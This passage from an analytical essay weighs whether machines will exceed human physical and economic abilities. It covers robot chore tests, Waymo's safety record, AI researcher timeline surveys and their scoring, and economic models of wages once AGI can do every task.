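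The recordings are also scarce. Open X-Embodiment, which pools data from 22 types of robot, has more than a million recorded movements. If each lasts 10 to 30 seconds, as in the demonstrations Holson describes, they total about 2,800 to 8,300 hours. A person who is awake for 16 hours a day gets that much experience in six to eighteen months.

Pooling data from different robots only partly solves this. Wai-keung Fung of Cardiff Metropolitan University explains in The Conversation's *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (2026) that a fixed arm can reach across a table without having to keep its balance, whereas a humanoid may have to shift its hips and feet to avoid falling over. One robot can learn from another where a shirt's shoulders are likely to be, but it still has to work out how to fold the shirt with its own body. Copying software therefore helps robots less than it helps chatbots,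 except among robots of the same model.

### Fifteen chores for an eight-year-old

Holson also proposed a "Robot Olympics" of fifteen chores, with bronze, silver and gold tasks in five categories. The chores include turning a sock inside out, using a key and washing a greasy pan, and Brooks writes that any eight-year-old can do them. Holson is Brooks's colleague and a critic of the field's methods, so he is unlikely to have picked tasks to make the robots look good.

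For its attempt, reported in December 2025, Physical Intelligence took its latest general model, π0.6, and trained it further on each task, in most cases with less than nine hours of new data. The robots completed the gold task in three categories and the silver task in the other two. They went through a self-closing door, used a key, cleaned a greasy pan, turned a sock inside out and picked up mock dog mess with a bag. The two gold tasks they missed were hanging up a dress shirt that starts inside out, which was impossible because the gripper doesn't fit inside a sleeve, and peeling an orange, which the robot could do only with a tool that the rules forbid.

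On average, the robots succeeded in 52 per cent of attempts and got 72 per cent of the way through a task. A child would presumably score close to 100 per cent on most of these chores. People were still clearly ahead, although no earlier robot had demonstrated these tasks.

The company also gave the same additional training to an ordinary vision-language model, which had learned from web data but had no general training on robots. That model failed every task and got only 9 per cent of the way on average. Learning from web data apparently does very little to help a robot with a task such as spreading peanut butter, whereas experience of other physical tasks helps a great deal.

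A success rate of 52 per cent would be more useful than it sounds if the robot noticed its failures and tried again. If attempts were independent and failures did no damage, the robot would succeed 77 per cent of the time within two attempts and 95 per cent within four. In practice, a robot will often fail again for the same reason, and some failures, such as breaking a glass, make another attempt impossible. This is why Roberts and Fung both emphasize recovering from mistakes.

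A harder test for robots is working on tasks and in places they haven't trained for. Physical Intelligence trained its model separately for each chore. Nine hours is very little data for machine learning, but a person who has never seen a dog-waste bag needs only about a minute to learn the task. Wang Xingxing, the founder of the robot maker Unitree, told the Chinese news agency Xinhua that robots need retraining for every new assignment, and called this the biggest bottleneck in the humanoid industry. His complaint is more convincing than a critic's would be because he sells humanoids.

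Homes make the problem worse because clothes, toys and pets move around constantly. Fung writes that no system can yet reliably carry a basket to the washing machine, sort the clothes, take them out, hang them up, and then fold and iron them. Demonstrations of folding alone can make a robot look much closer to doing all this than it is, since the robot usually starts with the shirt in front of it.

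### Brooks's argument about video

Companies that build humanoid robots hope to make up for the shortage of robot data with video of people. Brooks reports that Figure plans to teach its robots from everyday first-person video. Tesla has workers do chores while wearing helmets and backpacks fitted with five cameras. Such video is far cheaper to collect than demonstrations on robots.

Brooks thinks this can't produce dexterity. Enthusiasts point out that machine learning has succeeded with speech, images and language by learning directly from huge amounts of data, with few human ideas built in. Brooks replies that engineers had first made sure the data contained the right information in a suitable form. In speech recognition, for example, programs typically cut the sound into frames of about 25 milliseconds and separate it into frequency bands. The learning built on decades of work by telephone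 engineers, who had found which parts of a voice a listener needs.

Much of what matters in using the hands is force and touch, which video doesn't record. When someone turns a key in a stiff lock, a camera captures the motion of the fingers but not how hard they press or the slight give just before the lock turns. More video won't supply that information. Brooks calls it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect that humanoids will do manual work as well as people, and more cheaply, within decades.

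One reply is that video contains some information about force. A sponge flattens when someone squeezes it, and a fingertip turns pale when it presses on something hard. A network could learn to estimate forces from such signs, though probably not well enough for a stiff lock, where almost nothing changes visibly.

The robots from Physical Intelligence are better evidence against Brooks's general view that robots will remain clumsy for decades. With simple grippers, they used a key, which requires more precision than Holson's estimate of one to three centimetres, and did several other chores that Brooks had cited as examples of skills robots lack. But they had learned mainly from experience on robots, and the model with only web training failed, which supports Brooks's view that watching isn't enough.

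Physical Intelligence mostly agrees with Brooks on that point. It compares learning a physical skill to learning the violin, where even an expert's instructions are only a starting point and the student has to practise. It expects video of people to become more useful once robots have basic skills. Robots can also practise on real objects through reinforcement learning, and a robot with force sensors would then record the data that Brooks says is missing.

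Both sides have money at stake. Physical Intelligence develops the models, and Brooks mentions that his own company builds wheeled warehouse robots. He recalls investors asking why anyone would bother with these, since they expected humanoids to take most human jobs within two years.

Robot hands are another obstacle. Brooks says that the gripper with two parallel fingers, which dates from the mid-1960s, is still the most common robot hand. Nobody has built jointed fingers that are strong and durable enough for real industrial work. To find out whether a robot's hardware or software is limiting it, engineers can have a skilled person operate it. If the operator can button a shirt through the robot's hands, the hands are good enough and the software needs work. If the operator also fails, the robot needs better hands or better sensors.

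Brooks's argument does little to refute the claim that machines will win in the long run. It concerns robots with a particular design and way of learning, and he expects plenty of humanoids in fifteen years, though he thinks they will look like neither today's humanoids nor people. Even if he is right about video, engineers could build better sensors and collect different data. That would be expensive, but he gives no reason to think it is impossible.

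### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are the best example of machines doing skilled physical work among the public every day. Waymo, owned by Alphabet, gives more than half a million driverless rides a week. According to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026), the company analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had.

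An average American drives about 13,500 miles a year, so 270 million miles is equivalent to 20,000 years of driving. That distance is enough to compare injuries but not deaths. The US has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven, so human drivers would cause only about three deaths over 270 million miles, and a difference of one or two could easily be luck.

Waymo did the analysis itself, and a company has some freedom in choosing which drivers and roads count as comparable, but a fivefold difference is hard to produce through favourable choices alone. A more important limitation is that the human figure includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Because it reflects how people actually drive, it is the right standard for deciding whether to let the cars on the road, but not for deciding whether machines have passed the best people. Many drivers never injure anyone, and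 no machine can have fewer than zero injury crashes. To compare Waymo with the best drivers, researchers would need to pick a large group of careful ones in advance and follow them for hundreds of millions of miles.

On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways. Several had driven into a closed construction area, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions, but it paused freeway rides across the country for the second time that year. Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) reports that Waymo did not yet have a fix for one of its recalls that month.

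Hardly any sober person would try to drive around a police roadblock. A machine can therefore perform much better than people on average and still sometimes make mistakes that people almost never make. Whether it exceeds people depends on the measure. The evidence favours the machine on injuries per mile on city streets, but people appear to be better at handling unusual road closures. Because every car in a fleet runs much the same software, a single error can appear in many cars at once, as it did here, though the company can also correct it in all of them at once.

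### Humanoids in paid work

Robots have done paid work in factories for sixty years. Most are arms fixed in one place on production lines, where engineers can arrange for every part to arrive in the same position. In warehouses, machines with suction cups now do much of the packing. Brooks notes that shippers have moved to soft packaging partly because suction cups can pick it up quickly. Businesses can often automate a job by changing the task, so a machine can take over the work even if it lacks the worker's dexterity and would lose a contest on the original task.

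Makers of humanoid robots promise to make such changes unnecessary, because a robot with a human shape could use tools, stairs and shelves designed for people. But experts say humanoids are still used mostly for demonstrations, performances and research, according to a Fortune article (2026) about the Beijing Games. ABC News quotes China's official newspaper as saying that "housekeeper" and "caregiver" robots are still in the pilot phase, though Chinese state media otherwise promote the industry heavily.

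Sales figures don't show how much work humanoids do, because laboratories, theatres and other robot companies also buy them. People's Daily reports that China's larger robotics companies took in more than 300 billion yuan (about $44 billion) in 2025, but that figure covers the whole robotics sector. To measure the work, researchers would need to track individual robots at a customer's site and record their paid hours, their output, how often people stepped in, and how long they were down for repairs.

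Remote operation matters most for the cost. The organisers of the Games gave a robot only half credit in the work events if someone controlled it remotely, and an employer might be harsher. Leaving out repairs and electricity, the cost of replacing an hour of human work is roughly

```
cost  =  (P / H  +  w / n) / s

P  =  price of the robot
H  =  hours it works before it wears out
w  =  hourly wage of a remote operator
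n  =  number of robots each operator looks after
s  =  the robot's speed compared with a person's
```

Suppose a hypothetical robot costs $50,000, lasts 12,000 hours and works at half a person's speed. If each robot needs its own operator at $20 an hour, replacing an hour of human work costs about $48. If one operator can look after ten robots, the cost falls to about $12. Free robots would save only $8 in the first case. Cheaper manufacturing therefore makes little difference for a slow robot that needs constant help, but a robot that rarely needs help could become competitive quite suddenly.

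Politics may also delay humanoids in some countries. Gil reports that in July 2026 the American communications regulator moved to ban humanoid imports over security concerns, and Chinese companies make most of the world's supply.

### Endurance, energy and repair

A robot doesn't get muscle fatigue, but its battery runs down. In *Watch a robot dog run a marathon faster than the average human*, the engineer Katie Byl says that the humanoids racing in China needed a support team to jog alongside and swap their batteries several times.

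Krywko's article describes RAIBO2, a four-legged robot that needed no such team. The robot, from the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology, ran a marathon on one battery charge in 4 hours, 19 minutes and 52 seconds, slightly faster than the average human finisher but more than two hours slower than the best. Its designers found that walking robots lose about two thirds of their energy as heat in the motors and electronics. They made the legs lighter, improved the motors, and used the weight saved for a bigger battery. They also trained the robot in simulation to put its feet down softly.

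At least one robot, RAIBO2, uses less energy than an average human runner to carry each kilogram one metre. A runner who weighs 70 kilograms burns roughly 3,000 kilocalories in a marathon, or about 3.5 kilowatt-hours. However, a person steered the robot, which had a camera but no software to interpret the road. Its designers acknowledge that such software will use more power, and they are working on smaller networks to limit the increase.

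The robot RAIBO2 has a projected range of about 40 miles. Ultramarathon runners cover more than 100 miles, and they can refuel almost anywhere that sells food. With fresh batteries and a mechanic, a robot could presumably keep going longer than any person, since it doesn't need sleep. Whether robots or people have more endurance therefore depends on what support the rules allow.

Whether people or robots are better at recovering from damage also depends on whether the rules allow outside help. Without it, people win easily. A cut finger heals in a week or two while its owner carries on working, and bones and muscles adapt to the loads they carry. No robot in these contests could do anything similar, and helpers carried several of them off the track. If outside help is allowed, robots may already win for any injury as serious as a broken bone, because a technician with a spare part can replace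 a robot's broken arm in far less time than a person's takes to heal.

The human body's greatest remaining advantage is probably the range of things it can do. Tiangong Ultra can't play table tennis at Ace's level, and Ace can't run. An ordinary adult does both badly, but can also make a sandwich, carry a sleeping child upstairs and find a coin in a pocket by touch. This range doesn't count under the weak version of the claim, which lets a different machine win each test. The strong version requires one machine, or one team of machines, to have all of these skills at once. Physical Intelligence has made some progress towards that by starting from a single general model for all its chores, but its robots still needed separate training for each.

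No machine yet matches people in many everyday physical abilities, including doing all the laundry in a stranger's house, learning a new manual task from one demonstration, and healing a wound without help. Researchers could test the first two cheaply. They could take a robot and an eight-year-old to an unfamiliar kitchen, show each of them once how to make a sandwich and clear up afterwards, and then leave the room. They should record the time taken, the number of things broken, and how often someone had to come back to help.

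## What experts and forecasters expect

Trends and contests show how good machines are now, but nobody can extrapolate from them several decades ahead with much confidence. Another way to estimate a date is to ask people who know AI well. In the best-known series of such surveys, run by the research group AI Impacts, AI researchers gave two very different dates for what looks like the same event.

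### The survey of AI authors

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) describe the October 2023 survey in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They invited researchers who had published in 2022 at any of five leading AI conferences or in one journal. They offered each participant $50 and kept the invitation vague to avoid attracting only people with strong views. Of the 18,459 people with working addresses, 2,778 (15 per cent) responded. The results could be skewed if people who expect fast progress were more likely to reply, but Grace and colleagues found no sign of a large effect. A larger survey by O'Donovan and colleagues had a response rate of 4 per cent, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*.

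One question was about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents had to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and to ignore tasks on which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. They estimated when such machines would be feasible, not when people would use them. The definition is close to the claim that machines will exceed every measurable human ability, but it also requires the machines to be cheaper than human workers.

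Each respondent matched three probabilities with three dates. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and then averaged the curves. The average curve reaches a probability of 10 per cent in 2027 and 50 per cent in 2047.

Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps require judgement calls. A single date can hide a lot of disagreement. Suppose, to take an extreme case, that 51 of 100 researchers are sure machines will outperform people by 2040, and the other 49 are sure they never will. The average probability reaches 50 per cent by 2040, but if two of the 51 change their minds, it never does.

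The form of the question also affected the forecasts. Half of the respondents gave a year for a set probability, while the other half gave a probability for a set year. The first group's answers put an even chance 17 years away, in 2040, and the second group's put it 34 years away, in 2057.

### Why two similar questions gave dates 69 years apart

Another question was when machines would be able to carry out every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people, again ignoring adoption and the advantages of being human. The average probability reached 50 per cent only in 2116.

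This gap is strange because a job consists of tasks. If machines can do every task a surgeon does, better and more cheaply, they can presumably do the surgeon's job. A critic wondered in *AI Impacts Survey* whether respondents expected people to have such machines and leave them unused for generations. Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap but suggest several possible explanations.

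Only respondents asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue undisturbed. Those asked about occupations could allow for wars and other disasters, but they would have to expect a great deal of disruption to add 69 years. They may also have estimated when employers would actually replace people, although they were told not to.

Respondents may also have thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". If so, the gap would be a rough estimate of how much longer robots will take than software. But most of these researchers apparently weren't thinking of manual trades. When the survey asked for an occupation that would be among the last to become automatable, the most common answers were in computing and mathematics, followed by the sciences and then healthcare. Management and the arts were also in the top five.

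The order of the questions seems a more likely cause. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents had given dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. They therefore had a hard case in mind, and the date for all occupations can't be earlier than the date for the hardest one. Someone who reads "every task" without first answering such questions may picture only typical tasks. AI Impacts could test this by asking half the respondents to name the hardest task they can think of before they give a date for all tasks.

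### How the dates have moved

The gap is older than the 2023 survey. AI Impacts asked both questions in 2022, and *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports answers from 352 researchers in 2016. These are the years in which the average forecast reached 50 per cent:

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | about 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
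| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The forecast date for tasks hardly moved in six years, then came forward by 13 years in the 14 months that included the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The date for occupations came forward by 48 years. Over the same 14 months, forecasts for 32 narrower tasks moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. If researchers based their broad forecasts on their forecasts for narrower tasks, the shifts would probably have been more similar. The broad forecasts may partly reflect how excited or gloomy the field was at the time.

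Other surveys give dates in the same range. The median respondent in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) expected an even chance of high-level machine intelligence around 2040 to 2050. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) gives 2060, based on a 2019 survey whose definition required machines to do only "almost every" task. The 2019 survey also included some people who had been surveyed in 2016. Their average date had moved from 2062 to 2076, but the group was too small to rule out chance.

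The surveys also asked about particular kinds of work, and here the researchers seem to have had the order wrong. In 2023 they expected robots to be able to fold laundry within ten years and to wire a new house in 17, a job that still requires an electrician. They expected AI to take 22 years to prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal, and 27 years, until 2050, to solve a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. Todd (2026) reports in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that when AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 researchers in December 2024, their median date for solving such a problem was about 2054. Todd adds that AI seems to have solved a Millennium problem in September 2026. In November, computer checks confirmed Alpöge and Claude's proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis.

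Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has also run monthly surveys to track the beliefs of a panel of computer scientists, economists, technologists and members of the general public (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The median expert expected AI to be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). But an average would match almost no expert's opinion on whether AI will solve a Millennium problem by 2040, because a quarter of the experts put the chance at 81 per cent and another quarter put it at 30 per cent.

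### Eighteen months of scored forecasts

In October 2026, Todd compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what had happened. Superforecasters and the general public had greatly underestimated the pace of AI progress. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. The leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic, and what they promised within six months typically took six to 18 months to arrive.

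Todd was one of the forecasters, and was more bullish than most on the first two measures here:

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming) score, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Task length at 80% success, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
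| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

Forecasters did better on the economy. Most of them expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there has been none.

Some forecasters expected faster progress than has occurred. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, describes AI automating its own research and reaching superintelligence during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write the scenario, acknowledged that measured progress had been slower than it predicted. They put the pace at about 65 per cent of the scenario's, an estimate they later raised to 75 per cent.

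Other forecasts were close. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a median forecast of 40 per cent on FrontierMath for the end of 2025, against an actual score of 40.7. The same forecasters underestimated scores on simple computer tasks by about 13 points and on the security test Cybench by 20. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed the 2016 survey's 32 milestones about six years later and concluded that, overall, the experts had got the pace "just right".

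Todd's misses are also not fully independent, because one wrong guess about a trend can make several forecasts wrong. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so Todd often chose a number halfway between the faster and slower trends. The faster trend continued, and every forecast that depended on it came out too low.

If the researchers surveyed in 2023 underestimated the pace by a factor of two, and that error stays the same, their forecast of 2047 moves to 2035 (12 years away instead of 24), and their forecast of 2116 moves to about 2070 (47 years away instead of 93). The answers to the two questions would still be about 35 years apart, so in this case the wording of the question matters more than a doubling of the pace. We can't infer from an error in the pace whether there is a ceiling, because forecasts that extend a fast trend stay accurate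 until the trend slows.

### Dates from late 2026

Early in 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) predicted AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly as early as 2027. Patel had seen how quickly AI improved at work that a program can check, and concluded that it would match the best AI researchers within a couple of years. AI would then speed up its own development, fitting many years of progress into one.

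The last step, from AI research to every field, is the weakest. A surgeon's skill depends on bodies and on slow feedback, and faster AI research can only partly shorten that feedback. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) also accepts that current models are less productive at work because they learn poorly, and thinks it naive to expect them to automate all office jobs already.

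The forecasters of the AI Futures Project revised their forecasts even faster. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that the most bullish of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had given even odds that a "superhuman AI researcher" would exist before 2029, meaning an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. By 10 November all of them thought it would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed AI down. They changed their minds largely because METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed, but that estimate depends on a scale without reliable units.

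Kokotajlo debated the researcher Ege Erdil later that month. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo puts the chance that an intelligence explosion yields AI better than any human expert before 2029 at over 50 per cent, and Erdil puts it at about 20 per cent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, an older interview with Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, gives one argument for a slower schedule. The argument is that the industrial revolution needed changes in farming, transport, law, finance and cities as well as more horsepower, and that very smart AI would likewise be only one part of a wider change.

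Full automation by 2040 is compatible with Patel's date of 2030, because even after machines match the best experts in every field, it could still take ten more years to get enough robots, factories and permits for them to take over the work. Erdil and Kokotajlo directly disagree only about how likely the explosion is before 2029, and they agree that their probabilities are not hugely different.

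For physical work, Erdil expects AI to be able to control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed in 2027. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, expects bipedal robots to be doing useful work beside tradespeople in April 2028. Their arrival on time would clearly confirm Clark's prediction, but a robot that hands tools to an electrician is still far from being able to wire a house. Researchers could check both predictions within two years, which makes them more useful than most dates in the surveys.

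### Disagreement about whether it will happen at all

These people disagree about timing, while many sceptics doubt a particular method. In a March 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76 per cent of 475 AI researchers thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI (Voss, *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*, 2026). In November 2026, the panel of Stanford's long-running AI100 study found that scaling was hitting limits (Constantin, *Stanford AI100 report*, 2026). Someone can accept both findings and still expect a different method to succeed in 2050.

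Narayanan and Kapoor come closer to predicting a lasting plateau, but only for political forecasting and persuasion. Their broader view of AI as a "normal technology" doesn't depend on models being disappointing. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they warn that readers who accepted this view because GPT-5 disappointed them may not have understood it.

The AI Impacts surveys could hardly detect a belief that machines will always fall short of humans at something. Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution to each person's answers, and its cumulative curve always rises towards 100 per cent. A researcher who thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that machines will ever outperform humans at everything might answer 10 per cent within ten years, 20 per cent within 20 and 35 per cent within 40. The fitted curve would still rise past 40 per cent, as if she expected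 machines to do so eventually.

Some respondents wrote "never" or "infinity" instead of a number of years, and Grace and colleagues recorded these answers as 100 million years. The answers are ambiguous, because someone who thinks the chance will never reach 90 per cent may still think it will reach 80.

In another question, respondents were asked to assume that machines could already do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to estimate how likely AI was to be vastly better than people 30 years later. The median answer was 60 per cent. The other 40 per cent covers both slow progress and a plateau, but the question assumes that machines would already have passed people in either case.

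In a future survey, researchers could ask experts how likely it is that machines will still be worse than people at some measurable task after another thousand years of undisturbed research. The answers would show how many experts believe in a permanent human lead, and repeating the question would show whether that number was rising or falling. The answers would be weak evidence about the limits of machine ability, since the experts have mostly seen the same machines and read the same papers, and none of them has seen a machine reach its limit at everything.

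## Economic models of work when machines are better at everything

Even if machines come to do every task better than people, people may still have work. Managers already hire assistants who type more slowly than they do, because a manager's time is limited. Economists disagree mostly about what such work would pay and who would own the machines.

### Comparative advantage and the wage limit

Suppose that people and machines can both make shirts and cut hair. This is what each can do in an hour:

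| | Shirts | or haircuts | Shirts given up for each haircut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 40 | 20 | 2 |
| Person | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

The machine is 40 times as fast as a person at making shirts and ten times as fast at cutting hair. But one haircut takes the machine as long as making two shirts, while it takes a person only as long as making half a shirt. The person therefore has a comparative advantage in haircuts, meaning she gives up less to provide each one. If a haircut trades for one shirt, both she and the machine's owner gain. She can cut hair for an hour and get two shirts instead of the one she could have made. The owner gets two haircuts for two shirts, instead of losing four shirts while the machine cuts hair.

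That doesn't guarantee a good wage. Suppose anyone can rent a machine for $2 an hour. In that hour it cuts as much hair as a person does in ten hours, so no employer will pay a person more than $0.20 an hour for the same work. In general:

```
highest wage  =  hourly rent of a machine / hours a person needs to match it
```

A woman who earns twenty cents an hour cutting hair can buy four shirts with an hour's pay, because the machine makes shirts for five cents each. Before there were machines, an hour's work made only one shirt. But machines can't make some things cheaply, such as land. If the land that grows a day's food rents for more than the $1.60 she earns in eight hours, she can't live on her wage.

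Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, argues against people who cite comparative advantage as a reassurance. The principle shows that both sides gain from trade, but it is compatible with a wage too low to buy food. *Why I’m worried about job loss* adds that the principle also does not predict how many jobs there will be.

### When machines or land are scarce

The wage limit depends on the rent of a machine, which can be far above the cost of running it. *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, from the economics newsletter Noahpinion, describes an AI doctor whose one-hour appointment is worth $1,000, while a human doctor's is worth $200. The same computing power could earn $2,000 an hour doing electrical engineering, so nobody will use it to see patients, and the human doctor keeps her job although the AI is five times as good. With the rent at $2,000,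 the limit on her wage is $400 an hour, which is more than the $200 her work is worth.

But a rent of $2,000 is also a strong reason to build more computers. If there were so many that the best remaining use for one was worth only $100, the AI would see the patient, and the human doctor could charge at most $20. Noahpinion replies that a richer society will keep finding valuable new uses for AI, so the rent won't collapse. That is true if demand for computers grows faster than supply, but comparative advantage alone doesn't determine whether it will.

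Energy and land are different from computing because people need them too. When cars arrived, horses still had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but the land under their stables and the time of the people who looked after them had better uses. People still keep horses for entertainment, as *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out, but far fewer than before. Noahpinion accepts that people could suffer in the same way if AI's owners bid up the price of energy, and favours legal limits on how much energy and land data centres can use.

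Barnett uses a standard production function to show how scarce land can push wages down:

```
Y = A · L^a · K^b · W^c        with a + b + c = 1

Y = output        A = level of technology
L = labour, by people and AGIs together
K = capital, such as factories and roads
W = land
```

If *c* is 0.1 and both labour and capital grow a thousandfold on the same land, output grows only about 500-fold, so each worker's wage halves. Technology that doubled productivity would make up for this, and Barnett expects progress to keep wages up for many years. Progress can't do so forever, because growth of just 1 per cent a year would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹ in 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

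In January 2025 Barnett estimated a one in three chance that wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. These are guesses rather than results of the equation, and they cover only wages. People could still live on dividends, welfare or charity.

### Bottlenecks

Machines probably won't take over every task at once. In the meantime, the tasks they can't do may become more valuable. Suppose a house takes one person a month to design and a month to build, and 20 people can do either job. They finish ten houses a month. If AI then does the design for almost nothing, all 20 can build, and they finish 20 houses a month. Each worker now produces twice as much, so wages can double.

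Design and building are complements: more of one is of little use without more of the other. However good the AI gets at design, the 20 builders can't finish a twenty-first house, so building becomes the bottleneck. If software can do office work many years before robots can wire a house, electricians and nurses could do very well in the meantime. Once robots can do the building for a tenth of a builder's pay, builders' wages fall by up to 90 per cent.

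The example also assumes that designers can learn to lay bricks. If ten of the 20 can only design, they lose their income, the number of houses stays at ten, and the gains go to the ten builders or their customers.

### Korinek and Suh's race between automation and capital

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, turn the idea of bottlenecks into a model of the whole economy. They divide all work into small tasks and rank them by how much computing a machine needs to do them. As computing improves, machines can do a growing share Φ of the tasks, and only people can do the rest. If *K* is the amount of capital and *L* the amount of labour, people earn more than machines as long as

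```
K / L  >  Φ / (1 − Φ)
```

This condition compares the capital available for each automated task with the labour available for each remaining one. While it holds, labour is scarcer than capital and wages are high. Once it fails, there are too many workers for the remaining tasks, and some have to compete directly with machines. Wages then fall to what the same amount of capital earns, even though machines still can't do every task.

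In one of their examples, there is ten times as much capital as labour, and tasks are strong complements. As machines take over more tasks, the wage rises to nearly seven times its starting level when about 83 per cent of tasks are automated, then falls back to that starting level by 91 per cent. Shortly before the fall, workers in such an economy could reasonably conclude from decades of rising pay that automation was good for them.

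Capital doesn't stay fixed, because people invest more when machines become more useful, and that raises wages again. Korinek and Suh therefore describe a race between automation and investment, and simulate four versions of it:

| Scenario | Tasks left for people | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Fall by 1% a year but never run out | Rise with output, which grows about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | None after 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
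| Aggressive AGI | None after 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many disappear quickly, but a long tail remains | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

In both AGI scenarios, output eventually grows by 18 per cent a year. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) notes that wages can also collapse without AGI if automation goes too fast. With the numbers Korinek and Suh use, wages grow fastest in the long run if machines take over 9 per cent of the remaining tasks every year. If machines take over more than 18 per cent a year, investment can't keep up and wages collapse.

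These figures depend heavily on assumptions. Nobody has measured how much computing every human task needs, so the shape of the distribution of these requirements, which determines whether wages rise or collapse, is a guess. The 18 per cent figure comes from values the economists chose for the productivity of capital, how fast it wears out and how patient people are. They also assume that no truly new tasks appear, because they regard new jobs as new combinations of existing mental steps.

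Two of Korinek and Suh's extensions to their model have opposite effects on wages. If a fixed resource such as minerals accounts for a tenth of production, wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual, and labour stops being scarce after 25. If AI also automates research, wages can rise without limit. Korinek and Suh don't combine the two extensions, so their model doesn't show whether wages eventually rise or fall.

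Their basic model also has a single household that owns all the capital and does all the work. When its wages collapse, its investments more than make up for the loss, but a family that owns no capital would have no investment income to offset lost wages.

### Restrepo's economy without bottlenecks

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) focuses mainly on the economy's long-run outcome. It assumes that, with enough computing power, AGI can do all useful work, including physical work through machines, and that computing power keeps growing. Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if the economy can't keep growing without more of it, as with producing energy or food. He calls other work, perhaps hospitality or crafts, supplementary because the economy can keep growing even if the amount of that work stays the same.

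Machines eventually take part in all bottleneck work. If all work is of this kind, output becomes

```
Y     =  A · (Q + H)
wage  =  A · (computing needed to do that person's work)

Q = all the computing in the economy
H = computing needed to do everything that people do
A = output from one unit of computing
```

In these models, people and computers make each other more productive until machines are better at everything. After that, human work only adds to total output, and a worker is worth exactly as much as the computing she saves. This limit also applies to supplementary work. If human potters charged more than the cost of the computing needed to replace them, customers would use machines instead.

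Restrepo argues that AGI can't leave any bottleneck work entirely to people, because the supply of computing grows while the number of people doesn't. This holds even though comparative advantage seems to suggest that AGI should specialize and leave some of that work to them. If only people produced food, growth would stop when food ran short, so machines have to produce food as well. In the example of shirts and haircuts, machines would soon be cutting hair too, because 20 people can't cut a whole country's hair.

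In Restrepo's model of an economy with AGI, labour's share of income is at most *H* / (*Q* + *H*), where *H* is the computing power of all human brains and *Q* is that of machines. This limit shrinks towards zero as *Q* grows. If a brain does 10¹⁸ calculations a second, eight billion people do about 10²⁸. Restrepo cites an estimate that computing could one day reach 10⁵⁴, which would make people's share at most about 10⁻²⁶. Output in that economy would barely change if half of us stopped working, whereas today's economy would collapse.

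Workers can still earn a decent wage from a tiny share of total income if that income is large enough. Restrepo argues that in a competitive market, workers as a group earn at least as much as they did before AGI, because they could otherwise set up a zone without it and produce as much as they used to. He acknowledges that this fails if the people in the zone need land or materials that AGI's owners also want.

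In *Discussion*, their comments on Restrepo's chapter, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) raise another problem with his comparison. Restrepo starts from an economy with no automation by computers, whereas today's economy is partly automated. In Korinek and Suh's example, the wage rises and then falls back to its level before any automation, so workers lose nothing by Restrepo's comparison, but anyone who was earning the peak wage loses 85 per cent of it.

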